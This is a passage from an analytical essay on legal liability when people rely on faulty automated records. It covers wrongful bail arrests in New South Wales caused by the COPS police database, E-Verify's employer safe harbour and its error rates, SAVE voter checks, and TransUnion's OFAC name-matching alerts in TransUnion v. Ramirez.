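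The Register's *Computers locking up kids in NSW* (2011) blamed poor communication between COPS and JusticeLink, the courts' computer system. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Justice and Equity Centre dates the trouble with COPS to 2005, and JusticeLink took over criminal cases in the Local Court only in August 2009, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Auditor-General's Report Financial Audits Volume Eight 2010* (2010). The Register also reported that police could check by looking people up in JusticeLink, and that their critics accused them of relying on COPS alone.

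A wrongful arrest did not reliably lead anyone to correct the entry behind it, either. A court had lifted the bail curfew on Einpwy Amom, a refugee from Sudan, but in March and April 2010 one officer arrested him three times in about two weeks for breaking it. Each time, police held him overnight and the Children's Court released him the next day. Amom recalled that the judge apologised to him the second time. The officer might have had an excuse for the first arrest, but it is hard to think of one for the third, after the court had released Amom twice.

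Tara El-Masri, who was 17, told police that she was not on bail, and her mother showed them the court papers. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Police to Pay for Wrongful Detentions*, the officers called the papers unacceptable, though they were better evidence than the police's own. If the family's account is right, the officers showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

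### Why an honest officer can still be liable

False imprisonment is the civil wrong of detaining someone without lawful authority. The claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally detained them, and the defendant must then show a legal power to do so. Whether the defendant was careless is irrelevant, and good faith is no defence, as O'Brien and Canceri explain. An officer who means to detain someone has the necessary intention, even if he sincerely believes that the law allows it.

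This is because this area of law protects liberty rather than punishing bad conduct. Claimants don't have to prove any injury beyond the detention, and damages can cover humiliation as well as lost time.

In *Abdel-Hady v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), the High Court, Australia's highest court, applied the principle to a much more sympathetic mistake. Immigration officers had detained people under legislation that the court had interpreted as allowing it. The court later overruled that interpretation, and the government argued that its reliance on the earlier ruling was a defence. The court disagreed, although it did not decide whether anyone was entitled to damages (Codea, *High Court rejects novel Commonwealth defence to unlawful immigration detention*). Since relying on a High Court ruling is not a defence in itself, relying on a database entry can hardly be one. An officer who relies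 on a wrong entry needs a statute that makes the arrest lawful despite the mistake.

The State of New South Wales pays because legislation makes it vicariously liable for wrongs that its police officers commit. The officer's honesty doesn't help the State, since the officer has still committed the wrong. Claimants also don't have to establish which office was to blame, a question left open in *Evans*, so Konneh did not have to find the person who should have updated his entry.

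### What officers were allowed to get wrong

In Konneh's case the State relied on a single defence, section 50 of New South Wales' *Bail Act 1978*. It allowed an officer to arrest someone without a warrant if the officer reasonably believed that "a person who has been released on bail" had broken the terms of that bail or was about to. This could mean that the officer only has to reasonably believe the person is on bail, or that the person must actually be on bail before the officer has any power to arrest.

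According to Jones Day's *State-Based Class Actions Available in Australia* (2013), the State argued that a reasonable belief made the arrest lawful even if the officer was wrong about the bail. The plaintiffs argued that the section excused mistakes about what a person had done, but not about whether the bail or its conditions existed. One practical argument for that distinction is that an officer who sees someone outside a shop at night may have to judge quickly whether they are breaking a curfew, whereas a court has already decided whether there is a curfew and recorded its decision.

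Justice Garling of the state's Supreme Court gave his answer on 27 September 2013, in *Konneh v State of New South Wales (No 3)*. It fell between the two positions:

| What the officer got wrong | The State's position | The plaintiffs' position | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person was on bail at all | Lawful if the belief was reasonable | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| What the bail conditions were | Lawful if the belief was reasonable | Unlawful | Lawful if the belief was reasonable |
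| Whether the person had broken a real condition | Lawful if the belief was reasonable | Lawful if the belief was reasonable | Not in dispute |

Garling relied on the old rule of interpretation that a statute takes away personal liberty only if its words are clear. He thought letting police arrest people on a mistaken belief that they were on bail would be a "significant abrogation" of that liberty, and he found no clear indication that Parliament had intended it. Both sides agreed that Konneh was not on bail, so the State had no defence left and was liable to him and to everyone else in the class who had not been on bail.

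Claimants whose bail conditions had changed could still lose, but the State had to prove reasonable grounds for each arrest. Garling warned that this might be "very difficult" where an officer could readily have checked the conditions. For claimants, the distinction between having changed bail conditions and not being on bail is rather arbitrary. Konneh and Amom each spent at least one night in custody because of an outdated entry, and neither had broken any rule that applied to him. But because Amom had been on bail, he still faced an argument about what the officer reasonably believed.

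Garling had decided how to read the statute, but the reliability of COPS was still a matter for evidence. PIAC's *Court win for wrongful imprisonment of children*, published on the day of the judgment, overstated the decision by saying it made clear that bail information on COPS was unreliable.

### A firearm warning in England

An English court had earlier been much more willing to accept a police computer entry. In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire*, police stopped a car because its windscreen was damaged and ran a routine check on the police national computer. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, an entry included a warning that the occupant might be armed. Officers called a rapid response team, which handcuffed a passenger, searched him roughly and took him to a police station. The police found no weapon and released him.

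He sued for false imprisonment and won at trial. According to the Litigation Letter's *Wrongful Arrest*, the judge was not satisfied that the arrest was lawful because the police had not shown that the officer who made the entry had reasonable grounds for it. In January 2001 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, holding that the reasonable-grounds test applies to the arresting officer and not to whoever entered the information. The judges reasoned that since police may act on a tip from a member of the public, they may also act on "an apparently responsible entry in the computer".

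*Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police*, a case summary, explains that the judges did set a limit. An arresting officer can never be a "mere conduit" for someone else, so a superior's order to arrest somebody is not enough by itself. An entry is different because it gives the officer information on which to base a suspicion. That difference is fairly small when the entry is a short warning that the officer cannot assess.

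Differences in the law and the circumstances help reconcile *Hough* and *Konneh*. The English officers needed only a reasonable suspicion, which can turn out to be false, whereas in New South Wales the power to arrest depended on the person actually being on bail. Officers at the roadside also can't safely spend an hour checking whether a passenger has a gun, but they can usually make a telephone call before acting on a suspected curfew breach. Still, the trial judge's approach in *Hough* had the advantage of requiring the police to account for the warning itself. Under the appeal ruling, the passenger lost without anyone having to explain why it was there.

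### Whose knowledge counts

A test based only on the arresting officer's state of mind favours uninformed officers, as it did in the Kansas case. Konneh's lawyers tried to address this by alleging that senior police knew the bail information on COPS was often wrong but did not require officers to check it against the prosecutor's file, the court file or JusticeLink before making an arrest.

The State asked the court to strike out these allegations, arguing that what senior officers knew was irrelevant unless the arresting officer knew it too. It cited a ruling on arrests in Northern Ireland that the judges in *Hough* had also considered. In 2011 Justice Hoeben removed the passages but let the plaintiffs rewrite them in more detail. Garling later allowed the argument to proceed, and the Court of Appeal refused the State permission to challenge his decision. According to PIAC, this left Konneh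 free to argue that the law should treat officers on the street as knowing what their superiors knew.

The parties settled, so no court decided whether he was right, and the allegation that police knew about the errors remains unproven. The government at least had warning, because PIAC had been urging it to fix COPS for more than five years before the suit.

### The settlement and the missing count

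The parties agreed terms on 31 July 2015, and the Supreme Court approved them in February 2016, by which time the case bore Amom's name. The State paid more than A$1.85 million to over 50 young people, an average of about A$35,000 each, with compensation for every unlawful arrest. Claimants had to register by 9 October 2015, which was an obstacle because many of those entitled to money did not know they had a claim. A third of the class members known to the lawyers were Indigenous, and most came from non-English-speaking backgrounds. Some had been 13 or 14 when police arrested them, an age when few people read legal notices in newspapers.

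Nobody knows how many people the errors affected. The Justice and Equity Centre estimates at least 100 young people between 2007 and 2014. In 2011, a PIAC solicitor estimated two wrongful arrests or detentions a week, which would mean about 700 over seven years. Police could have narrowed the range, but in 2013 they declined to reveal the full extent of the problem to an ABC radio investigation (reposted by PIAC). Calculating how often a COPS entry was wrong would require both an exact count of the errors and the number of correct arrests for breach of bail.

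The evidence that police fixed the problems is just as weak. On the day of the 2013 judgment, police said they had fixed them, according to another ABC report that PIAC carried. But the Justice and Equity Centre counts wrongful arrests into 2014, and when the case settled, PIAC (2015) was still asking the government to fix "any remaining problems with COPS". Damages alone had not prompted a quick repair, since the State's compensation bill already ran into the millions before the class action began.

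### A new bail law and another wrong entry

New South Wales' *Bail Act 2013* took effect on 20 May 2014. Under section 77, an officer who reasonably believes that someone has broken a bail condition, or is about to, can respond in several ways, including a warning, a notice to attend court or an arrest. The officer must consider how serious the breach is, whether the person has a reasonable excuse, their circumstances and whether something short of arrest would be enough.

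It was once unclear whether an officer who skipped this step had acted unlawfully. In 2023 a single judge held that a reasonable belief in the breach was enough. The Law Society Journal's *Criminal law May 2024* (2024) reports that the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Bugmy v Director of Public Prosecutions*, so officers must now weigh the listed factors before they act. An officer who arrests someone because of an on-screen record, without weighing those factors, can therefore break the law even if the record is correct.

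The new section may be less protective in one respect. It no longer contains the phrase "a person who has been released on bail", on which Konneh's claim succeeded, so the State could now argue that a reasonable mistake about whether bail exists is a defence. But a court would still expect clear words in the statute before allowing police to detain someone who was not on bail.

In July 2018, four years into the new law, an officer at Moss Vale police station arrested a man for breaching bail conditions that COPS listed but no court had imposed. The state's District Court ruled on the arrest in 2026, in *Darling v State of New South Wales*. According to LEAP's *Darling v State of New South Wales* (2026), an AI-generated summary published by the legal software company, the judge accepted that a police database can sometimes support a reasonable belief but found that it did not in this case.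 The judge also found that the officer had not adequately considered the section 77 factors. The judge awarded compensation for this arrest, but not exemplary damages, which are meant to punish.

The number of bail decisions creates many opportunities for further errors. In the year to June 2023, 38,859 adults and 4,107 people under 18 received bail with conditions, according to *Bail compliance checks in NSW*, a paper by LECC, the state's police oversight body. A court can change any of those conditions, and police need to know when it does. COPS still runs on an outdated mainframe. Police first tried to replace it in 2006, and the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Upgrades to core policing technology* (2026) lists June 2031 as the expected finish date for the replacement programme. The auditors examined how police planned, bought and managed the new technology, but did not examine how many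 of the old system's bail entries are wrong.

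## E-Verify, which protects employers who rely on it in good faith

New South Wales had to pay when its police officers made honest mistakes. The US Congress chose almost the opposite rule for E-Verify, the federal system that employers use to check whether new employees may work in the United States. An employer that acts in good faith on a wrong result does not have to compensate the worker, and usually no one else has to.

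U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs E-Verify with the Social Security Administration. Nearly 1.4 million employers were using it by mid-2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Participation is voluntary for most of them, but federal agencies and many federal contractors must take part. In *E-Verify* (2025), her testimony to a House subcommittee, Rosemary Jenks counted 21 states that require some or all employers to use the system. Jenks campaigns on immigration and wants Congress to make E-Verify compulsory nationwide.

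### From a new hire to a final flag

Suppose a hospital hires a nurse who became a US citizen in 1990 and never told Social Security. Under the time limits in USCIS's *E-Verify User Manual* (2025), the check would go like this:

1. The nurse fills in Form I-9, the federal form on identity and the right to work, and shows her driving licence and Social Security card. The hospital enters her details in E-Verify no later than the third business day after she starts work.
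2. E-Verify compares the details with Social Security's records. Her name and number match, but the record still lists her as a noncitizen. The system then searches Homeland Security's naturalisation records, which lack most cases from before the mid-1990s.
3. Nothing confirms her citizenship, so the hospital receives a tentative nonconfirmation, also called a mismatch.
4. The hospital has 10 federal working days to tell her in private, give her a written notice and record whether she will contest the result.
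5. If she contests it, she has eight federal working days to telephone Homeland Security or visit a Social Security office. The hospital may not dismiss her, suspend her or cut her pay in the meantime.
6. If she proves her citizenship, the result changes to "Employment Authorized". If she doesn't contest the mismatch or cannot resolve it, she receives a final nonconfirmation, and the hospital may dismiss her.

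Noncitizens' details have to match both agencies' records, which makes a mismatch more likely. If Homeland Security's records don't match, agency staff search other databases by hand before the employer sees a flag. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), an audit by a research company for Homeland Security, estimated that 90% of the final flags in these cases were correct, and that without the manual search only about 58% would have been. The search provides corroboration because it uses different records.

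A worker who contests a flag also depends on staff following procedure. Social Security staff are supposed to log each contest in a separate computer system, but they often forget or don't know why the worker has come. In fiscal 2009, about 7,700 workers successfully contested a Social Security mismatch. Westat found that 60% of them were cleared by a last automatic check of their updated records, because nobody had logged their visits. Without that check, they could have received a final flag despite following all the instructions in the notice.

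### Who pays when the flag is wrong

The U.S. Congress created the programme through the *Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act* of 1996. Section 403(d) protects participating employers from civil and criminal liability "under any law" for "action taken in good faith reliance on information provided through the confirmation system".

This gives an employer a defence if it dismisses an authorised worker after a wrong final flag and the worker sues, or if it hires an unauthorised worker after a wrong clearance and the government prosecutes. Section 403(d) requires good faith but, unlike most of the tests for police officers, does not mention reasonableness. A court might still doubt the honesty of an employer that ignored something obvious.

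Other parts of the statute push employers towards dismissal. Congress set a fine of $500 to $1,000 per worker for employers that keep someone after a final nonconfirmation without telling the government. The law also presumes that an employer that keeps such a worker is knowingly employing someone without permission to work, unless the employer can show otherwise. An employer that never tells a worker about a tentative flag faces no matching fine. The government can expel that employer from the programme, but it had not expelled anyone for misuse when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Employment Verification* in 2010.

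An employer that dismisses someone over a tentative flag breaks the rules and would struggle to claim good faith. But GAO found that federal law offered no protection or remedy to workers who lost their jobs because an employer had ignored the programme's rules. Employees who received a wrong final flag had no formal way to appeal it, and no way to seek compensation if they lost their jobs over it. The U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality* lets a worker file a charge over an "unfair immigration-related employment practice", which helps if the employer discriminated by citizenship or national origin, but not if the employer followed every step and received a wrong answer.

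Congress required the Social Security Administration and the immigration service to update their information "in a manner that promotes the maximum accuracy" and to correct errors promptly. But the provision does not compensate workers if the agencies fail to do so.

E-Verify (2025) reported that some workers with Social Security mismatches might have received final nonconfirmations even after going to a Social Security office to resolve them. The error affected cases that employers had referred between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Employers had to open a new case for each affected worker, according to the law firm BAL (2025). A new case corrects the result but doesn't restore a lost job or lost wages. An employer that had already dismissed someone because of the error would have had a strong claim to the safe harbour, since it had waited for the final result as the law requires.

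### Two ways of counting wrong flags

In fiscal 2009, employers ran almost 8.2 million new hires through E-Verify. GAO reported that the system confirmed 97.4% of them immediately and flagged the other 2.6%, or about 211,000 people. About 0.3% of all new hires were confirmed after being flagged, and about 189,000 people received final nonconfirmations. The agency could not tell how many of the 189,000 had no right to work, how many had chosen not to contest, and how many had employers who never told them they could.

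Westat used two measures of error for the same year. The first is the share of workers whom the system wrongly flagged at first but eventually confirmed. It was 0.3% overall, 0.2% for citizens and 1.5% for noncitizens. Among noncitizens, it was 0.7% for permanent residents and 4.2% for everyone else. These rates come from the records of every case, not a sample. But they count only workers who contested the flag and won, so the true overall rate is at least 0.3%. If every employer had hidden every notice from workers, the measured rate would have been close to zero.

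The second measure is the share of final nonconfirmations that were correct, which is their positive predictive value. Nobody had checked the truth of each case, so Westat had to estimate it from the number of successful contests. Let *c* be that number, *i* the share of wrongly flagged workers whose employers properly told them, and *w* the share of those workers who then won. Then

wrong final flags = *c*(1 − *iw*) / (*iw*).

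Westat took *i* to be 70% and *w* to be 92%, using assumptions from its previous evaluation. At those rates, about 64% of wrongly flagged workers cleared their names. The published totals imply that *c* was about 21,700, so roughly 12,000 of some 190,000 final flags, or 6%, were wrong.

By the same figures, the chance to contest raised the share of correct flags from about 84% at the tentative stage to 94% at the final stage. Westat estimated that 99% of the final flags would have been correct if every authorised worker had learned of the flag and how to contest it. Better notices could therefore have removed most of the remaining errors without any change to the databases.

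The 6% depends heavily on how many employers passed on the notice. Keeping the other numbers the same and changing only that assumption gives quite different results:

| Wrongly flagged workers whose employers told them | Wrong final flags | Share of all final flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 25,500 | 13% |
| 70% (Westat's assumption) | about 12,000 | 6% |
| 90% | about 4,500 | 2% |

Los Angeles County followed up its own cases and found a much worse result than the national estimate. According to the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify*, the county reported in 2008 that 27 of its workers had received final nonconfirmations from Social Security, and that 20 of them were authorised to work. Twenty-seven cases at one employer are too few to overturn the national estimate, but they suggest that a national average is a poor guide for any particular employer.

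Most of the errors had ordinary causes. Of the authorised workers who received final flags, about 35% had claimed citizenship that the system could not confirm, and about 33% had a name that did not match Social Security's record. Social Security is not automatically notified when someone becomes a citizen or changes their name. Changing a name in the immigration records cost between $330 and $460, which Westat called a strong disincentive to reporting the change.

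### Why an uncontested flag is not proof

Contesting a flag can also correct the record behind it. Social Security staff had to change the stored record in 94% of the cases where workers resolved a name mismatch. The next employer to check those workers should then get the right result.

Errors in Homeland Security's files were harder to correct. GAO found that E-Verify staff could not correct records belonging to other parts of the department, so the same worker might face the same flag at each new job. Workers had eight working days to begin contesting a flag, but to learn which record had caused it they had to make a formal Privacy Act request, which took 104 days on average. Credit-reporting law at least gives people a right to dispute an entry with the company that reports it.

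The official figures for fiscal 2024, which Jenks gave to Congress, cover about 43.5 million checks. The system confirmed 98.3% of the workers automatically. The rest had a mismatch:

| What happened after the mismatch | Workers |
|---|---|
| The system later confirmed the worker | 72,121 |
| The worker contested it and received a final nonconfirmation | 7,323 |
| The worker did not contest it | 234,660 |
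| The case was unresolved or still in process | 414,966 |

Jenks told the subcommittee that an uncontested flag "generally means they were unauthorized aliens". That is probably true of many workers who do not contest, because someone using another person's Social Security number has little reason to visit a federal office. But of the workers whose cases ended in either a confirmation or a failed contest, 91% turned out to be authorised. These workers are not typical, since people who expect to win are more likely to contest. Even so, the figure shows that a tentative flag is weak evidence against a worker who disputes it. It does not establish how many of the workers who did not contest could have won.

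Authorised workers may not contest a wrong flag because their employer doesn't tell them about it, they don't understand the notice, or they find another job before the deadline. In a survey of 2,320 employers that GAO cited, 17% admitted restricting a worker's assignments until E-Verify confirmed the worker was authorised, although the rules forbid it. Another 15% delayed training and 2% cut pay. Some employers also break the rules by checking people before hiring them, and an applicant who never hears back doesn't learn there was a flag to contest. Of 396 workers who described their status at the time of the check, 114 said they were still applicants.

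Most of the workers in the table did not get a decision. The unresolved group includes cases that employers closed because the worker had left, and nobody knows how many of them were authorised. Figures for the first half of fiscal 2025 have the same gap. Of 21.3 million new hires, 0.19% were confirmed as authorised after a mismatch, 0.03% contested and lost, 0.52% did not contest, and 1.46% were unresolved or still in process in late September 2025.

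According to the National Immigration Forum, the agency has not reported a rate of wrong final nonconfirmations since 2009. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that slightly more than 3% were wrong in fiscal 2016, assuming that this rate rises and falls with the rate of wrong tentative flags. If the assumptions behind the 2009 estimate still held in fiscal 2024, the 72,121 workers who got their tentative flags corrected would imply about 40,000 other authorised workers who did not get theirs corrected. The true number could be well below that, because the agency has been able to email workers directly since 2013, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2019) notes. Workers who receive the email don't have to rely on their employer to tell them about the flag.

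An error-rate audit could replace these assumptions. The agency could sample uncontested flags, search passport and naturalisation files more thoroughly, and check how many of the flagged workers later passed E-Verify at another job. This would miss authorised workers who never applied elsewhere, but it would not require workers to come forward.

### A police officer whom E-Verify had cleared

E-Verify can also be wrong in a worker's favour. In July 2025, immigration agents arrested Jon Luke Evans, a reserve police officer in Old Orchard Beach, Maine. Homeland Security said that Evans, who came from Jamaica, had overstayed his visa since October 2023, and that he came to its attention when he tried to buy a gun. The town had checked him in E-Verify before he started work, and the result showed that he was authorised to work.

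Homeland Security's spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, accused the police department of "reckless reliance" on E-Verify. She said the E-Verify result did not excuse the department for arming Evans without properly checking his legal status. The police chief, Elise Chard, replied that the town had done what the federal government asked and would not have hired Evans if the government had flagged him. She thought Homeland Security was trying to shift the blame. Evans agreed to leave the country the following month.

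If the accusation is that the town should not have hired him, it fits badly with the 1996 statute. Section 403(d) protects employers who act on information from the system, as the town did, and a confirmation also creates a presumption that the employer did not knowingly hire someone without permission to work. The government can rebut that presumption, but it would need evidence that the town knew or suspected he lacked that permission. Agency staff told Westat about employers who submitted documents they strongly believed to be fake, so that E-Verify would be responsible for the dismissal. If the system cleared the worker instead, such an employer could hardly claim to have relied on the result in good faith. Nothing Homeland Security said about Old Orchard Beach suggested that the town had such doubts.

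Calling the town reckless implies that it knew E-Verify was unreliable. The system has a serious weakness, since it can confirm someone who is using another person's genuine details. Westat estimated that it gave the wrong answer for about 54% of unauthorised workers, according to the American Immigration Council. But the same government that complained about the town's reliance on E-Verify tells employers, in the USCIS manual, that it is "the best means available" to confirm that new hires may work. It also forbids employers to specify which documents a new employee must show, other than to require a photograph on an identity document. Jenks points out that employers who ask for extra documents risk a civil rights suit. An ordinary employer that distrusted the result would have had few lawful ways to check it.

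Homeland Security has a better argument about the gun. Federal law generally bars people who are in the country unlawfully from having firearms, but E-Verify checks only whether someone may work. Some people whose visas have run out have valid permission to work while the government considers their application to stay. A result of "Employment Authorized" could therefore be correct for someone who is not allowed to carry a gun. The safe harbour covers reliance on the information that E-Verify provides, which did not include whether Evans could legally be armed. A police force also investigates its recruits more closely than a shop or a restaurant does, so it is fair to expect it to check this separately.

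Even so, the criticism does not explain why Homeland Security's own system cleared a man whom the department considered an obvious case. If the clearance was wrong, the error was in a system that the department runs and whose records it keeps. Otherwise, the town was right that he was permitted to work.

### Checking voters with a related system

The same agency runs SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which government bodies use to check immigration status. The Trump administration overhauled it in 2025 so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls. *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026) reports that, by the government's count, states made about 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026.

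Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* that SAVE had mistakenly flagged some foreign-born citizens as potential noncitizens. Outdated citizenship records are a likely cause, as they were for many workers whom E-Verify wrongly flagged.

No one appears to have done a national audit of how many flagged voters are citizens. The share could be high even if SAVE rarely makes a mistake, because few noncitizens register to vote. A false positive rate of 0.02%, a tenth of E-Verify's 2009 minimum for citizens, would produce about 12,000 wrong flags in 60 million queries.

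Election officials who write to voters flagged as possible noncitizens face the same problem as E-Verify's auditors. A voter who doesn't answer may be a noncitizen, or may have moved or thrown the letter away. Counting silence as confirmation of the flag would make the system look more accurate than it is and remove eligible voters from the rolls.

On 22 June 2026, the federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan barred the government from using the overhauled SAVE system. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) reports that she found Congress had expressly forbidden the government to centralise Americans' personal information in this way, and that the agencies knew it. She also accepted that the system could lead states to remove eligible voters from their rolls. Homeland Security's general counsel, James Percival, responded that the left was fighting to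 stop the government from solving problems "they insist do not exist". NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that in September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system again for now. An election was approaching, and the administration was also using SAVE to compile lists of adult citizens in each state.

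## Terrorist-list alerts on credit reports and the duty of accuracy

An authorised worker who loses a job over a wrong E-Verify result usually has nobody to sue, but someone who loses a loan over a wrong credit report can often sue the company that compiled and sold it, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 imposes a duty of accuracy on such companies. A dispute at a car dealership in California led the Supreme Court to decide who can sue to enforce that duty.

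On 27 February 2011 Sergio Ramirez, a commercial painter, went to a dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a Nissan Maxima. After they agreed on a price, the dealer ran a credit check on the couple. Ramirez's report, from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, carried an alert that his name matched a name on a Treasury Department list. The salesman told him that he was on a "terrorist list" and could not buy the car. His wife bought it in her own name, and the family later cancelled a trip to Mexico because they were worried about the list.

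### A match on first and last names

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom it is generally illegal to do business. A merchant who deals with one of them risks a heavy fine. In 2002 TransUnion began selling businesses an add-on that checked each credit applicant against the list. Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2021) wrote in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* that the add-on compared only first and last names. For tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion also required another detail to match, such as an address or date of birth.

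The software matched Ramirez with two men whose entries gave birth dates in 1951 and 1964. His birth date, in 1976, was on the same report. Trial documents in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2021) include two other checks for the dealership that year, one on the same day, and neither found a match. It isn't clear whether the salesman had seen either result when he refused the sale. Ramirez testified that he asked the salesman to double-check and that the salesman wouldn't.

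Under Treasury guidance, the salesman was supposed to compare the full list entry with everything the dealer knew about the customer. TransUnion's standard contract also barred the dealer from turning anyone down "based solely on" an alert. But a dealer who wrongly clears a customer could face a fine, while one who wrongly refuses a customer loses at most a sale, and this dealer did not lose the sale.

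### Why the record keeper was the defendant

The Act divides responsibility between the agency that sells a report and the business that uses it:

| Who has the duty | When | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting agency | Preparing a report | "Reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" |
| Reporting agency | A consumer asks for their file | Disclose everything in it, with a summary of the consumer's rights |
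| Reporting agency | A consumer disputes an entry | Reinvestigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify |
| Business using the report | It refuses credit or a job because of the report | Notify the consumer, who can then get a free copy and dispute errors |

The last duty matters because, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told a Senate committee, the notice is how a consumer learns which agency supplied the report and how to challenge it. The duty does not require the business to check whether the report is right. Most courts have held that only regulators, not consumers, can enforce the notice requirement. A suit against the dealer under the Act was therefore unlikely to succeed, even though the salesman could have prevented the harm by comparing two dates.

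An agency that follows reasonable procedures is not liable for an error that gets past them, so the duty falls short of strict liability. If the agency was negligent, the consumer can recover only for harm they can prove. If it broke the Act wilfully, which includes recklessly, the consumer can instead claim statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving the size of the loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. Few lawyers would take a case for $1,000, but TransUnion had used the same matching procedure for thousands of people, who could bring a class action.

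TransUnion argued that matching by name was acceptable because its customers had to review each alert. The trial judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, did not accept this as a complete defence and left the question to the jury. She relied on an earlier appeals court ruling against TransUnion, which held that a company's private contracts cannot change its duties under federal law. A record keeper can require human review by contract, but it is still responsible for the quality of what it sends the reviewer.

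The Act also requires lenders and others who supply data to credit reporting agencies to investigate disputes. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that consumers can sue federal agencies under the Act, so a borrower can sue the government over a wrongly reported loan.

### The warnings TransUnion had received

The earlier ruling concerned Sandra Cortez, who had also tried to buy a car. TransUnion's report linked her to a Colombian woman named Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was 27 years younger. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $100,000. In August 2010 the appeals court upheld the finding that TransUnion's procedures were unreasonable, and said the company should at least have compared birth dates. It also rejected TransUnion's claim that the Act did not cover the alerts because an outside company, Accuity, stored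 the data.

Two months later OFAC's director wrote to TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent customers. TransUnion replied that fewer than 0.5% of its searches produced a potential match, but that figure does not show how many of the alerts were right. According to the appeals court opinion in Ramirez's case, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2020), TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was correct, so the share of correct alerts (the positive predictive value) may have been zero.

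TransUnion told OFAC that some customers' auditors and bank examiners wanted more potential matches, not fewer. An examiner can criticise a bank for missing a listed person, but is unlikely to hear about a painter who was wrongly flagged and couldn't buy a car.

In 2011 TransUnion's staff checked a set of alerts for false positives. They first advised against using birth dates to suppress alerts, because no such rule would remove only false ones. After meeting the company's lawyers in July, they proposed suppressing any alert where the birth years differed by more than ten. That rule would have cleared both Cortez and Ramirez, whose birth year differed from those of the two listed men by 12 and 25 years. But TransUnion went on matching by name alone until 2013. The staff's first objection was sound in principle, since a listed person might give a false birth date, but the company had no evidence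 that matching by name alone was catching any listed people.

### Two letters and few disputes

After leaving the dealership, Ramirez called TransUnion, whose staff told him repeatedly that he had no alert. The company then mailed him a credit report without the alert. A day later it sent a separate letter, "as a courtesy", to tell him that his name was a potential match to the OFAC list. The letter gave no instructions for disputing the match. Ramirez consulted a lawyer, wrote to TransUnion on 16 March and had the alert removed within a week.

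Correcting the flag was easy once he knew how to ask, but few people seem to have asked. TransUnion estimated that it sent such letters to 1,701 people in California from February 2010 onwards. About 84 Californians disputed an alert over the same period. Even if all 84 had received the letter, that would be only about 5% of recipients. As with E-Verify, the number of people who contest a flag is a poor measure of how many flags are wrong.

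### From $60 million to 1,853 claims

Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011. The class had 8,185 members. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors during those seven months. It had not done so for the other 6,332.

In 2017 a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the Act by using unreasonable matching procedures, leaving the alerts off the reports it sent to consumers, and omitting the summary of rights from the second letter. It awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. In 2020 the appeals court let all 8,185 members recover but limited punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

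One of the three appeals judges, Margaret McKeown, dissented in part. She accepted that Ramirez had suffered and that the 1,853 could sue over the matching, but she objected that the jury had heard almost nothing about anyone else. No evidence showed that other class members had lost credit, felt distress, or even opened the letters.

The Supreme Court largely agreed with her in June 2021, by five votes to four. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete harm. Kavanaugh wrote that Congress can create a new legal right, but that violating it does not by itself cause such a harm. Courts must ask whether the injury closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. He compared the alerts with defamation, which requires the false statement to reach a third party.

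The 1,853 met that test. TransUnion objected that the alerts were literally true because the names were potential matches. The majority thought a misleading label was close enough to a false one, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021). But for the other 6,332, Kavanaugh compared the alert to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer, and wrote that a letter that is not sent "does not harm anyone," as quoted by Courthouse News.

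The majority also rejected the argument that these people deserved damages for the risk that TransUnion would send the alerts later. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary, a serious and imminent risk of harm can justify an order to prevent it, but a claim for damages needs more, such as evidence that the harm occurred or that the risk itself caused distress. Only Ramirez could sue over the two mailings, because nobody had shown that the mailings harmed anyone else.

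Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, joined by Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. According to SCOTUSblog, he argued that courts had long allowed people to sue over violations of their private rights, those belonging to them individually, without proving further harm. The Act gives each consumer a right to careful treatment of their own file. Public Citizen's *Supreme Court Limits FCRA Standing in TransUnion v. Ramirez* reports that the majority instead saw the suit as an attempt to enforce "general compliance with regulatory law". Thomas also thought it was common sense that a letter linking someone to terrorists or drug traffickers is harmful.

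Kagan, in a separate dissent, agreed with the majority that plaintiffs need a concrete injury. But according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, she would defer to Congress on what causes harm or a risk of it, unless its view was unreasonable. She did not think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. The figures support her, since about 23% of the class had a report go out in only seven months. McKeown's complaint still has some force, because the lawyers could have called other class members to testify about opening the letters and chose not to.

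### The incentive to correct a flag early

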